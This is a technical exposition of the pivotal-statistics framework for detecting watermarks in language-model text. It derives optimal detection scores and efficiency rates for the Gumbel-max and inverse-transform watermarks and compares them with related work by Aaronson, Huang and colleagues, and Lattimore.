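# The pivotal-statistics framework for detecting watermarks in language-model text

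## Watermark detection as a hypothesis test

A watermark in language-model text is a statistical pattern that the model's operator hides in the choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with the operator's secret key can test a text for it. A teacher might test a student's essay, or an AI developer might test web pages that may end up as training data. Watermarks do not depend on style, unlike detectors that look for machine-like writing, which grow less reliable as models write more like people.

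In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Xiang Li, Feng Ruan, Huiyuan Wang, Qi Long and Weijie Su treat testing for a watermark as a problem in classical statistics and ask which test is best. They posted the paper in April 2024, and the *Annals of Statistics* published it in February 2025. Ruan works at Northwestern University, and the others work at the University of Pennsylvania.

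A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Hello, world!" is four tokens. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models and 50,272 for OPT-1.3B. At each step t, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution, P_t. Li's (2025) lecture *Statistical Inference in Large Language Models* gives the example of a text that begins "I saw a cat on a", where the model might assign 25% to "mat", 13% to "carpet" and 5% to "boat". An ordinary model then draws one token at random with those probabilities.

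A watermarked model replaces the random draw with a calculation. A hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) takes the secret key and the preceding text and returns a pseudorandom number, ζ_t, which looks random to anyone without the key. For some watermarks, ζ_t is a list of numbers. A fixed rule, the decoder, then uses P_t and ζ_t to choose the next token, w_t. The watermark is unbiased if the decoder picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, averaged over the possible values of ζ_t. An unbiased watermark does not reduce the quality of the text.

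The simplest case in the paper, which Li and colleagues call a "baby watermark", has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. The pseudorandom number ζ is uniform between 0 and 1. The decoder picks token 0 if ζ is at most P_0, the probability of token 0, and picks token 1 otherwise. Since ζ falls at or below P_0 with probability P_0, the watermark is unbiased. But it leaves a trace: 1s tend to go with large values of ζ and 0s with small ones. A verifier who has the key can recompute every ζ_t from the text and add up

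(2w_t − 1)(2ζ_t − 1)

over all the tokens. Each term is positive when token and number agree (a 1 with ζ above one half, or a 0 with ζ below it) and negative when they disagree. A large sum points to a watermark.

The verifier flags text as watermarked when the test statistic exceeds a threshold. It can err by flagging text that has no watermark (a false positive, or Type I error) or by missing text that has one (a false negative, or Type II error). Lowering the threshold makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely. Statisticians usually fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level α, such as 5%, and then look for the test with the lowest false-negative rate.

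### Two working hypotheses

To calculate either error, one needs to know how tokens and pseudorandom numbers behave together. Li and colleagues make two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the numbers behave as independent draws from one known distribution, and that each ζ_t is independent of the tokens before it. This is literally false, because the hash function computes ζ_t from those tokens. Cryptography justifies the assumption anyway, because without the key no feasible computation can distinguish the output of a good hash function from true randomness. The assumption also covers unwatermarked text, since the verifier runs that text through the same hash function. It fails when a phrase recurs and the same context produces the same numbers again. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

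The other assumption is that a writer without the key chooses w_t independently of ζ_t, given everything that came before. This seems hard to dispute for a human author, who cannot compute ζ_t. It holds equally for a different language model without the key, so the test separates text that carries this particular watermark from all other text, and a negative result is not evidence that a human wrote the text.

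Under these assumptions, detecting a watermark means testing whether the token and the number are independent at every step, as they are in unwatermarked text, or dependent because the decoder used the number to choose the token.

### Why the textbook test is out of reach

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test between two fully specified hypotheses that has the fewest misses at a given false-positive rate. The test divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under the other and compares the ratio with a threshold.

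Here the ratio is easy to write down. With a watermark, the token is a fixed function of P_t and ζ_t, so the observed token either matches the decoder's output or could not have occurred. Without a watermark, the token w_t turns up with some probability P_{t,w_t} whatever ζ_t is. (The paper models the human writer, too, as drawing from a next-token distribution.) The ratio of watermarked to unwatermarked probability is therefore

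1 / (P_{1,w_1} × P_{2,w_2} × … × P_{n,w_n})

if every token matches the decoder's output, and zero if even one does not.

This test would work very well if the two-token model always had P_0 = 1/2. Text written without the key would then match the decoder with probability 1/2 at each step, and would match for 20 steps in a row with probability of about one in a million.

The verifier cannot check for a match without knowing P_t. Suppose the token is 1 and ζ is 0.4. The decoder would have produced that token if P_0 was 0.3, but not if P_0 was 0.5. The verifier usually has no access to the model's probabilities. Even full access to the model would not be enough, because P_t also depends on the prompt, and the verifier sees only the finished text. Each token also has its own unknown P_t, so the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data.

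One option is to estimate the missing probabilities. *A Likelihood Based Approach for Watermark Detection* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2025) presents a detector, designed with short texts in mind, that uses next-token probabilities along with the key. Li, Ruan and their co-authors instead look for a summary of the data whose distribution in unwatermarked text does not depend on P_t.

### Pivotal statistics and the sum test

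A pivotal statistic, or pivot, is a number Y_t computed from the token w_t and the pseudorandom number ζ_t. Its distribution in unwatermarked text is known and is the same for every possible P_t.

In the two-token example, Y = (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1) is a pivotal statistic. Since ζ is uniform between 0 and 1, 2ζ − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1. The factor 2w − 1 is either +1 or −1, and in unwatermarked text it is independent of ζ. Multiplying by it therefore doesn't change the distribution of 2ζ − 1, which is symmetric about zero. So Y is uniform between −1 and 1, however strongly the writer favours 0s or 1s.

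A pivot is useful for detection only if its distribution shifts when a watermark is present, and shifts the same way for every P_t. The number ζ alone is a pivot, since its distribution is known and does not depend on P_t, but it is useless for detection. Watermarking changes the relationship between the tokens and the numbers, while the distribution of ζ stays the same.

Watermarking shifts the distribution of the two-token pivot Y upward. If p is the smaller of the two token probabilities, Y never falls below 2p − 1 in watermarked text. Without the watermark, Y would fall between −1 and 2p − 1 with probability p. The watermark moves that probability to the interval between 1 − 2p and 1, doubling the density there. The average of Y rises from 0 to 2p(1 − p).

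Reducing each pair (w_t, ζ_t) to one number loses information, which Li and colleagues accept in exchange for a known false-positive rate. They take the pivot for each watermark as given, because finding the best one is a non-convex optimisation problem that they leave unsolved. Every claim of optimality in the paper is therefore relative to the given pivot.

Once there is a pivot, the test is simple. Choose a score function h, apply it to each Y_t, add up the results, and declare a watermark if the sum reaches a threshold. In unwatermarked text the scores are independent draws from a known distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum is roughly normal when the text is long. The threshold is

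n·E0[h] + z·sqrt(n·Var0[h]),

where n is the number of tokens, E0[h] and Var0[h] are the mean and variance of the score in unwatermarked text, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen false-positive rate (about 1.645 for 5%). No P_t appears anywhere in it. For short texts, where the normal approximation is rougher, the verifier can simulate the pivot's known distribution and read the threshold off the simulated sums.

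In the two-token case with the plain score h(y) = y, each token's score has mean 0 and variance 1/3 in unwatermarked text, so for 200 tokens at a 5% false-positive rate the threshold for the sum is about 13.4. If the model's probabilities are always 0.9 and 0.1, the sum in watermarked text averages 36, and the verifier will seldom miss the watermark. If they are always 0.99 and 0.01, the sum averages about 4, and the text would need some 2,300 tokens for the average sum to reach the threshold for that length.

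### What has to be ruled out

In the extreme case of that example, P_0 = 1 and the decoder returns token 0 for every value of ζ. The token then carries no information about ζ, so Y is uniform between −1 and 1 and watermarked text is indistinguishable from unwatermarked text.

A cleverer decoder would not help, because the available evidence depends only on the model's uncertainty about the next token. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, prove that for any unbiased watermark the information in a token and its pseudorandom number equals the entropy of P, −Σ P_w log P_w. Information here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the watermarked distribution from the unwatermarked one, a standard measure of how fast evidence builds up. The entropy is zero when one token is certain.

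A guarantee that holds for every possible next-token distribution is useless, because the worst case includes text with no watermark signal. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the class of distributions. They call a next-token distribution Δ-regular if no token has probability above 1 − Δ. For example, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 between two tokens is 0.1-regular, while a split of 0.99 and 0.01 is 0.01-regular but not 0.1-regular. The restriction guarantees some uncertainty about the next token, since the entropy of a Δ-regular distribution is at least Δ. However, Δ-regularity is an assumption about the text, and real models violate it at some tokens for any useful value of Δ.

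### The efficiency rate

With a class of distributions fixed, one can ask how quickly false negatives disappear as the text gets longer. This is Theorem 2.1 of the paper. If every P_t lies in the class, then for long texts the probability of missing the watermark is at most about e^(−R(h)·n), where

R(h) = −min over θ ≥ 0 of { θ·E0[h(Y)] + log max over P of E_P[e^(−θh(Y))] }.

The limit superior of the n-th root of the miss probability is at most e^(−R(h)), where R(h) is the efficiency rate of the score h. E_P is the average in watermarked text when the next-token distribution is P, and the maximum is over all P in the class.

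The formula comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard way to bound the probability that a sum strays far from its average. The verifier misses the watermark when the sum of scores falls below the threshold. When that happens, e^(−θ × sum) is at least e^(−θ × threshold) for any θ ≥ 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its average divided by that level. So the miss probability is at most e^(θ × threshold) times the average of e^(−θ × sum).

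The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each token. Whatever the earlier tokens were, each factor's average is at most its average under the worst P in the class. The bound is therefore e^(θ × threshold) times this worst-case average to the power n.

For a text of n tokens, the threshold is n·E0[h] plus a term that grows only like the square root of n, so the threshold per token approaches E0[h] as n grows. Taking the n-th root of the bound, letting n grow, and choosing the θ that minimizes the result gives e^(−R(h)).

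This also explains why the chosen false-positive rate α does not appear in R(h). Moving α from 5% to 1% changes z, but z only multiplies the square-root term, which becomes negligible as the text grows longer. The choice of α still matters for a text of 100 tokens, but the theorem offers no guarantee at that length.

The bound is tight in the worst case if one distribution is the worst for every value of θ, which Li and colleagues show for the two practical watermarks they study. When every P_t in a text is close to that distribution, the probability of missing the watermark shrinks no faster than the rate R(h).

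For the two-token watermark with the plain score, they find the rate over the Δ-regular class to be

−min over θ ≥ 0 of log { [ (e^(θ(1−2Δ)) + e^(−θ(1−2Δ)))/2 − e^(−θ) ] / θ }.

At Δ = 0.1 the rate is about 0.054, so in the long run the bound on the miss probability halves about every 13 tokens. At Δ = 0.01 the rate is about 0.0006, and halving takes nearly 1,200 tokens. For small Δ the rate is close to 6Δ², so if the text is more predictable and Δ is ten times smaller, detection needs roughly a hundred times as many tokens.

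Proposition 2.1 of Li and colleagues appears to overstate how fast misses shrink when only some tokens are Δ-regular. It gives a rate of at least γR(h) when a fraction γ of the next-token distributions lie in the Δ-regular class and the rest can be anything. The proof in effect picks the best θ separately for the regular tokens and for the others, but a single test has a single θ, and the minimum of a sum can be greater than the sum of the minima. In a counterexample with the two-token watermark, half the tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half are certain. Then γR(h) is about 0.027, while the true exponent for the plain score is about 0.013. Including the certain tokens is worse than leaving them out, because they add noise to the sum and no signal. Misses still shrink exponentially in this example, but at about half the stated rate.

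### Choosing the score

So far the verifier has been free to choose any score function h, but the choice can matter a great deal. The two-token watermark is an extreme example. Suppose every P_t is 0.1-regular. Then Y never falls below −0.8 in watermarked text, but does so with probability 0.1 at each token in unwatermarked text. Let h be −1 when Y is below −0.8 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the verifier declares a watermark only if the total score is 0. For a text of 29 tokens, the false-positive rate is 0.9^29, just under 5%, and the verifier never misses a watermark. At the same length and false-positive rate, a verifier who simply sums Y misses nearly half of watermarked texts when the two token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

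This score depends entirely on the assumption, so it can fail just outside the class for which it is perfect. When the model is certain of the next token, Y falls below −0.8 one time in ten, with or without a watermark, and a single such value is enough to make the verifier miss the watermark.

Li and colleagues make the choice of h systematic by asking for the score with the highest efficiency rate. Since θh is itself a score function, θ can be folded into h, and the problem becomes

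min over h, max over P in the class, of { E0[h(Y)] + log E_P[e^(−h(Y))] }.

The problem can be viewed as a game in which the verifier chooses h to make the expression small, which makes the rate large. An adversary who knows h then chooses the next-token distribution that lowers the rate the most. The paper calls a test "optimal" if it has the best guaranteed exponent in this game, for a given pivot and a given class, among tests that add up one fixed score.

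If the class held a single distribution P, the Neyman–Pearson solution would apply to the pivot, and h(y) would be the log of the ratio of Y's density in watermarked text to its density in unwatermarked text. The rate would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the unwatermarked distribution of Y from the watermarked one. The problem is harder for a whole class of distributions because the expression is convex in h but generally not concave in P, so standard numerical methods are not guaranteed to find the true solution.

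The problem can be solved if the adversary's best choice of distribution barely depends on the verifier's choice of score. In the lecture, Li shows that if one distribution P* in the class is the most damaging choice against every score in some family, and the log-likelihood ratio built from P* belongs to that family, then this ratio is the optimal score and P* is the least-favourable distribution. Whether such a P* exists depends on the watermark. Li and colleagues look for one in two watermarks that work with full-sized vocabularies. The Gumbel-max watermark gives every token its own pseudorandom number, and the inverse-transform watermark shuffles the vocabulary and uses a single number to pick a place in it.

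## The optimal rule for the Gumbel-max watermark

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the Gumbel-max watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI, which later implemented it internally. *Palate cleanser* (Aaronson, 2023) links to a talk he gave on watermarking language models. Three years after that talk, he wrote in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (Aaronson, 2026) that he was surprised AI companies were starting to watermark text after all.

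### The decoder and its pivot

At each step the key supplies a pseudorandom number U_w, uniform between 0 and 1, for every token w in the vocabulary. The decoder picks the token with the largest value of

log(U_w) / P_w.

This value is always negative, so the selected token is the one whose value is closest to zero. A larger U_w or P_w brings a token's value closer to zero.

Suppose token w has the number u. It beats another token j if U_j is below u^(P_j/P_w). The numbers are independent, and the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − P_w, so w beats all of them with probability u^(1/P_w − 1). Integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives the probability that w wins, which is P_w, so the watermark is unbiased. Integrating only up to r gives P_w·r^(1/P_w), the probability that w wins with a number no greater than r.

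Li and colleagues show that this decoder is essentially unique among unbiased decoders that compute a value for each token from P_w and U_w, pick the token with the largest value, and still work when two tokens merge into one. All such decoders rank the tokens in the same order as log(U_w)/P_w.

The pivot Y is the number belonging to the chosen token. A writer without the key chooses the token independently of the numbers, so Y is uniform between 0 and 1 in unwatermarked text. In watermarked text, adding up the result above over all tokens gives the probability that Y is at most r:

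F_P(r) = Σ P_w·r^(1/P_w).

This is never more than r, so the watermark shifts Y upwards whatever the next-token distribution. The shift is larger when the chosen token is less likely. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, Y averages 0.91 when the decoder picks the 10% token but only 0.53 when it picks the 90% token, barely above the average of 0.5 for unwatermarked text.

Li and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this pivot. If the verifier replaces the unknown P_w in the likelihood ratio 1/P_w with the smallest value at which the token could have won, the ratio becomes the sum of −log U_k over the whole vocabulary, divided by −log U_w. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the sum is always close to the vocabulary size, so the ratio depends almost entirely on U_w.

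Since Y tends to be larger in watermarked text, any increasing function of r is a plausible score. Aaronson used −log(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. Two later papers used log r, which falls without limit as r approaches 0. For comparison, Li and colleagues add a simple rule that counts the tokens whose number is at least 1/e.

### The optimal score and its proof

Theorem 3.2 of Li and colleagues gives the score with the highest efficiency rate over the Δ-regular class. Let m be the largest whole number that does not exceed 1/(1 − Δ), and let q = 1 − m(1 − Δ). The least-favourable distribution P* gives m tokens the maximum allowed probability, 1 − Δ, gives one more token the remainder q, and gives every other token zero. The optimal score is

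h*(r) = log( m·r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−q)/q) ),

where the second term disappears if q is zero. For Δ below one half, P* is simply a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ.

The proof starts with convexity. For a fixed r, the second derivative of P_w·r^(1/P_w) with respect to P_w is r^(1/P_w)·(log r)²/P_w³, which is never negative. So F_P(r) is a convex function of P. The efficiency rate involves the average of e^(−h(Y)), and integration by parts turns this into

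E_P[e^(−h(Y))] = e^(−h(1)) + ∫ F_P(r)·e^(−h(r)) dh(r).

If h never decreases, the integral adds up values of F_P(r) with non-negative weights. The average is therefore convex in P too.

A convex function on a bounded convex set with finitely many corners reaches its maximum at a corner. If two tokens both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 − Δ, one can move a little probability from either token to the other without leaving the Δ-regular class, so the distribution lies between two others in the class and is not a corner. At a corner, therefore, at most one token has such a probability and the rest have probability 0 or 1 − Δ, which describes P* and its rearrangements. Rearranging the tokens does not change F_P, so P* is the worst case for every non-decreasing score.

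It remains to find the best score against P*. Let ℓ(r) be the log of the ratio of Y's density under P* to its density in unwatermarked text. For any score h, Jensen's inequality gives

log E_P*[e^(−h)] = log E0[e^(ℓ−h)] ≥ E0[ℓ] − E0[h].

So the quantity the verifier wants to minimize, E0[h] + log E_P*[e^(−h)], is at least E0[ℓ], with equality only if h is ℓ plus a constant. Differentiating F_P gives the density Σ r^(1/P_w − 1), and taking its logarithm at P* gives h*.

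No score, increasing or not, can do better than E0[ℓ] against P*. Since h* is increasing, P* is the worst distribution for it, so h* does at least this well against every distribution in the class. Li's lecture describes this situation, with the non-decreasing scores as the family.

### The case Δ = 0.1

When no token has a probability above 0.9, the least-favourable distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the optimal score is

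h*(r) = log(r^(1/9) + r^9).

This score is about −0.07 at r = 0.5, 0.32 at r = 0.9 and 0.65 at r = 0.99, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Aaronson's score is 2.3 at r = 0.9, 4.6 at r = 0.99 and 6.9 at r = 0.999. A few numbers very close to 1 can therefore dominate Aaronson's sum, even in unwatermarked text. Under the optimal rule, each of these numbers adds only slightly more to the sum than 0.99 does.

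The cap comes from the worst-case distribution P*, which gives only two tokens positive probability. At r = 1, the density of Y in watermarked text equals the number of such tokens, so under P* it is 2.

The table gives the efficiency rates at Δ = 0.1 and Δ = 1/2, along with the text length at which e^(−Rn) falls to 0.001 when Δ = 0.1.

| Score | Rate at Δ = 0.1 | Tokens to reach 0.001 | Rate at Δ = 1/2 |
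|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, h* | 0.0288 | 240 | 0.307 |
| Aaronson, −log(1 − r) | 0.0265 | 261 | 0.132 |
| log r | 0.0181 | 382 | 0.307 |

These lengths are useful for comparing exponents but are not predictions of error rates, because the square-root term in the threshold is still large at a few hundred tokens. For example, if every next-token distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the false-positive rate is 5%, a normal approximation for Aaronson's score at 261 tokens gives a miss probability close to 2%, not 0.1%.

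### Which of the older scores is better

Li and colleagues compare the older scores in Theorem 3.3. Aaronson's score has a higher rate than log r when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.178, and log r has the higher rate from there up to 0.99. They found the crossover point numerically. Each score also has a higher rate than the counting rule in the range where it leads.

In predictable text, much of the evidence comes from the occasional unlikely token, whose number is usually close to 1, where Aaronson's score rises steeply. In varied text, the watermark makes small numbers rare, and log r penalises them heavily. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and in 56.85% of them the top token had a probability above 0.82, the range in which Aaronson's score does better.

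At some values of Δ in the upper range, h* is only as good as log r, although the theorem states that it is strictly better throughout. At Δ = 1/2 the optimal score is log 2 + log r. Adding a constant to every score raises the sum and the threshold equally, so the two tests are identical, and both have the rate 1 − log 2, about 0.307. The tests are also identical at Δ = 2/3, 3/4 and so on, where P* is uniform over three, four and so on tokens, and h* is a constant plus a multiple of log r. Li and colleagues note in their appendix that the scores coincide when P* is uniform over the whole vocabulary.

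### What "optimal" covers

Using only sum tests with one fixed score loses no power in the worst case. If every P_t equals P*, the pivots are independent draws from a known distribution, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test based on them is more powerful than the test that sums h*, for text of any length.

A bigger limitation is that the score is optimized for the worst case. If every choice in a text is an even split between two tokens, the text is 0.1-regular, so the guarantee for Δ = 0.1 applies. The score for that Δ achieves an exponent of about 0.17 on this text, well above the guaranteed 0.0288. But log r achieves 0.307, so the worst-case optimal score gives up nearly half the available exponent. A verifier who could tell which tokens were hard to predict could also do better by varying the score from token to token. Li and colleagues leave this extension open.

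In *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) design the watermark together with the rejection region, which is the set of texts that the detector flags for a given key. They treat the whole text as a single outcome and don't fix the watermark or the pivot in advance.

If the detector knows the model and the prompt, the best scheme uses the key to determine the model's output, and the detector flags only that exact text. An outsider may produce some texts with a probability ρ above the allowed false-positive rate α, so the scheme includes such a text in the rejection region only a fraction α/ρ of the time. In a test with Llama2-7B-chat at α = 2% and ordinary sampling (temperature 1), this scheme needed 15 tokens on average, compared with 93 for Aaronson's watermark, whose detector did not use the model.

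For a detector that doesn't know the model, Huang and colleagues choose the rejection region at random, making it a fraction α of all possible texts. The watermarked model then produces texts in the region as often as its probabilities allow. This raises the miss rate by at most 1/e, about 37 percentage points, compared with a detector that knows the model. For example, if α = 5% and the model produces one of 20 texts with equal probability, a random region containing 5% of all texts excludes all 20 about 36% of the time. In those cases, the model can't produce a text in the region.

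Li and colleagues argue that this approach guards against too many worst cases, so its miss rate does not fall to zero, and that its rejection regions are exponentially large, which makes them impractical to compute. The practical objection is strong, since Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable watermark exists for each model but do not construct it.

The objection about misses is weaker. The 1/e loss applies when any language model is allowed, and Li and colleagues' efficiency rate is zero over that class. Huang and colleagues also show that the loss disappears when no single text is too likely. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution with entropy h, their scheme needs on the order of log(1/h)/h tokens for fixed error rates. They contrast this with the order of 1/h² tokens in earlier analyses, including Aaronson's.

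### A score that does not need Δ

A verifier has to choose Δ before using h*. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, keeps Aaronson's watermark and pivot but proposes a score without this parameter:

S(r) = min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − r)) − (2 − √ε), with ε = log(1/δ)/n.

Here δ is the false-positive rate, and the constant gives the score a mean of zero in unwatermarked text. The score follows a power law up to a cap. For 500 tokens and δ = 5%, the first term can reach about 12.9.

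This steep rise near r = 1 looks like the opposite of h*, which levels off. The two differ because h* uses a known Δ. When Δ is small, h* is close to zero except for numbers within roughly Δ of 1, where the rare token's numbers fall. Lattimore obtains the power law by averaging the evidence over the intervals from 0 to 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 7/8 and so on, so the score can detect rare tokens even when it is unknown how rare they are.

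The detection guarantee depends on the actual next-token distributions in the text. Each one contributes

G_ε(P) = Σ √(P_w(1 − P_w)) + (1/√ε)·Σ P_w(1 − P_w),

where the first sum covers tokens with probability above ε and the second covers the rest. If the total over the text exceeds a constant multiple of √(n·log n·log(1/δ)), the detector misses the watermark with probability at most 2δ. The constant in the proof is 1,920, so the theorem describes how detection time scales and is far too loose to tell a verifier how long a text must be.

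Suppose every step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1 − β and β. Lattimore's score then needs a number of tokens on the order of

log(n)·log(1/δ) / (β(1 − β)).

In Aaronson's analysis, detection requires a text length on the order of log(1/δ) divided by the square of the entropy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this length grows as 1/β² instead of 1/β, so making the rare token ten times rarer multiplies it by about a hundred instead of ten. Lattimore argues that this is a weakness of Aaronson's score itself. If a score's tails in unwatermarked text are exponentially thin relative to its standard deviation, a test based on its sum cannot improve on the 1/β² growth.

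The optimal score of Li and colleagues avoids this problem if the verifier sets Δ = β. Its rate is then about 0.18Δ when Δ is small, so the length needed is again proportional to 1/β. At Δ = 0.001 the rate is about 0.00018, seven times that of Aaronson's score, whereas at Δ = 0.1 it is only 9% higher.

Lattimore also proves a lower bound that applies much more broadly than the optimality result for h*. It covers every unbiased watermark that works token by token and every detector without access to the model, including detectors that don't use this pivot. In the two-token example, a detector with both error rates below δ needs at least log(1/(16δ)) / (64β(1 − β)) tokens. The power-law score matches the general bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions are independent draws from one source and that the source treats all tokens alike. Real text violates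 the independence assumption because each distribution depends on the words before it.

There is little experimental evidence for the new score. Lattimore reports only brief tests, without figures, in which it beat Aaronson's score on artificial examples such as the two-token one but did slightly worse on language data. He suspects that the extra logarithmic factor or the constants explain the worse result. In theory, too, the power law has a weaker guarantee than Aaronson's score when most tokens are certain and a fraction β are even splits between two tokens. Its bound is then log(n)·log(1/δ)/β², which is worse by a factor of log n. A rough substitute model that identified the nearly certain tokens would let the verifier ignore them, which would cut the required length to about 1/β.

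Lattimore says it is unclear whether the rule of Li and colleagues has a comparable guarantee for each individual text, since they designed it for the worst case. His argument about thin tails partly answers this. Once the verifier fixes Δ, h* is a thin-tailed score, so on text much more predictable than Δ allows, the required length grows like 1/β², as it does for Aaronson's score.

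## The optimal rule for the inverse-transform watermark

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues proposed the inverse-transform watermark in *Robust distortion-free watermarks for language models* (2023). At each step the key supplies a pseudorandom number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and a random shuffle of the vocabulary.

### Shuffling the vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens: "mat" with probability 0.5, "carpet" with 0.25, "boat" with 0.15 and "roof" with 0.1. The key shuffles them into the order boat, mat, roof, carpet, and the decoder lays their probabilities end to end in that order.

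| Token | Interval | Normalised rank |
|---|---|---|
| boat | 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| mat | 0.15 to 0.65 | 1/3 |
| roof | 0.65 to 0.75 | 2/3 |
| carpet | 0.75 to 1 | 1 |

The decoder picks the token whose interval contains U. If U is 0.7, the next token is "roof". However the tokens are ordered, each interval's length equals its token's probability, so the watermark is unbiased.

The pivot Y is the distance between U and the chosen token's normalised rank, which is its place in the shuffled order rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For "roof" the distance is about 0.03. If a writer without the key chose "boat" at the same step, the distance would be 0.7. Watermarked text tends to give small distances because a large U selects a token late in the order.

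The shuffle is what makes the distance a pivot. In unwatermarked text it gives the writer's token every rank with equal probability, independently of U, whichever token the writer prefers. In a large vocabulary, Y is then the distance between two independent uniform numbers, and the probability that it is at most r is

1 − (1 − r)².

The density is 2(1 − r) and the mean is 1/3. Li and colleagues find that the exact distribution is already close to this one with 100 tokens. Some later work flips the pivot so that large values point to a watermark, as they do for Gumbel-max. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) uses 1 − Y, which is at most r with probability r².

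The original detector adds up the distances and looks for a small total, which amounts to the score h(r) = −r.

### Why the exact distribution is intractable

The distribution of Y in watermarked text depends on where the shuffle puts every token, so the exact formula averages over all possible orders. Four tokens have 24 orders, but for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of orders has about 130,000 digits.

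For a single known next-token distribution, one could estimate the average by simulation. Finding the worst distribution in a class is harder because the Gumbel-max argument fails. That argument requires F_P(r), the probability that the pivot is at most r, to be convex in P. For the inverse-transform watermark, a sensible score decreases with r, which reverses a sign in the proof, so F_P(r) would need to be concave instead.

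The probability that the distance is at most a given value is not always a concave function of the token probabilities. With three tokens, the probability of a distance of at most 0.05 is 0.2 when the token probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and 0.133 when they are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A concave function would be at least 0.167 at the midpoint, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but the probability there is again 0.133. Li and colleagues plot another example in which the function is not convex either.

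### The limit for a large vocabulary

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the vocabulary grow without limit while one token keeps probability 1 − Δ and the others each get a tiny share of the remaining Δ. Their result, Theorem 4.1, has a short informal derivation.

Let X be the normalised rank of the dominant token. About a fraction X of the other tokens come before it, and together they have probability of about ΔX. The dominant token's interval therefore runs from ΔX to ΔX + 1 − Δ. If U falls in this interval, it equals ΔX + (1 − Δ)V, where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X. The distance is then

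|U − X| = (1 − Δ)·|V − X|,

which is 1 − Δ times the distance between two independent uniform numbers. With probability Δ, U falls on a rare token instead, and a similar calculation gives the same distribution for the distance. The watermark thus shrinks the whole distribution by the factor 1 − Δ, and the probability of a distance of at most r becomes

1 − (1 − r/(1 − Δ))², for r between 0 and 1 − Δ.

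The theorem requires the second-largest probability to approach zero faster than 1/log|W|, where |W| is the vocabulary size. Otherwise, depending on the shuffle, the total probability of the tokens ahead of the dominant one could be much larger or smaller than ΔX.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 1/log|W| is about 0.096. In the example "I saw a cat on a", the second most likely token, "carpet", has probability 13%, which is above that level. Convergence can also be slow. The error bound in the proof shrinks like the square root of the product of log|W| and the second-largest probability. Even if that probability is only 0.001, the square root is about 0.1, and the bound multiplies it by an unspecified constant.

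### The optimal score

The optimal score is the log of the ratio of the two limiting densities. Differentiating the two formulas gives

h*(r) = log( (1 − Δ − r) / ((1 − Δ)²(1 − r)) ) for r below 1 − Δ,

and minus infinity from there on. At Δ = 0.1 the score is 0.105 at r = 0, about −0.01 at r = 0.5, −0.48 at r = 0.8 and −2.2 at r = 0.89. A small distance earns little, while a distance near 0.9 costs a great deal. When Δ is small, the score is close to Δ·(2 − 1/(1 − r)) except near the upper end, so it still falls much more steeply at large distances than the original score −r.

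The proof takes the worst case over a class in which the top probability is at most 1 − Δ and the second-largest probability vanishes at the required rate. Lowering the top probability shrinks the distances, which raises any decreasing score, so the worst case is a top probability of exactly 1 − Δ. The log-likelihood ratio for that case is h*. Lemma 4.2 of the paper requires a "non-decreasing" score, which is an error because h* decreases in r and the proof depends on this.

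### An infinite efficiency rate

In the limit, watermarked text never produces a distance above 1 − Δ, while unwatermarked text does so with probability Δ² at each token. If the assumptions held exactly, a single such distance would prove that the text had no watermark.

At Δ = 0.1, a test that declares a watermark exactly when every distance is below 0.9 never misses one. It wrongly flags an unwatermarked text of n tokens with probability 0.99^n, so its false-positive rate is below 5% from 299 tokens on. The zero miss probability corresponds to the infinite efficiency rate that Theorem 4.2 establishes for h*.

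Although its rate is infinite, this test needs about 3/Δ² tokens, or nearly 30,000 at Δ = 0.01. Gumbel-max needs far fewer under the same conditions. Li and colleagues show in their appendix that, when one token dominates and the rest are tiny, the Gumbel-max pivot is practically 1 whenever the decoder picks a rare token. Unwatermarked text almost never gives such a value, so a single one is enough to reveal the watermark. At Δ = 0.1, the probability that a text of 29 tokens contains no rare token is 0.9^29, just under 5%. The best possible rate for Gumbel-max in this setting is only about 0.11, because a text may contain no rare token, but Gumbel-max still reaches low error rates with a tenth of the text that the inverse-transform test needs.

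The infinite rate also doesn't make h* the uniquely best score. When Δ = 0.1, a score that equals 0 up to 0.9 and −M above 0.9 has a rate of at least 0.01M, which grows without limit as M increases. By the paper's criterion, this crude rule is as good as the log-likelihood ratio.

### How one token can veto detection

Because h* is minus infinity for distances beyond 1 − Δ, a single such distance outweighs any amount of evidence for a watermark. The two-token watermark had a similar perfect score that failed just outside its class.

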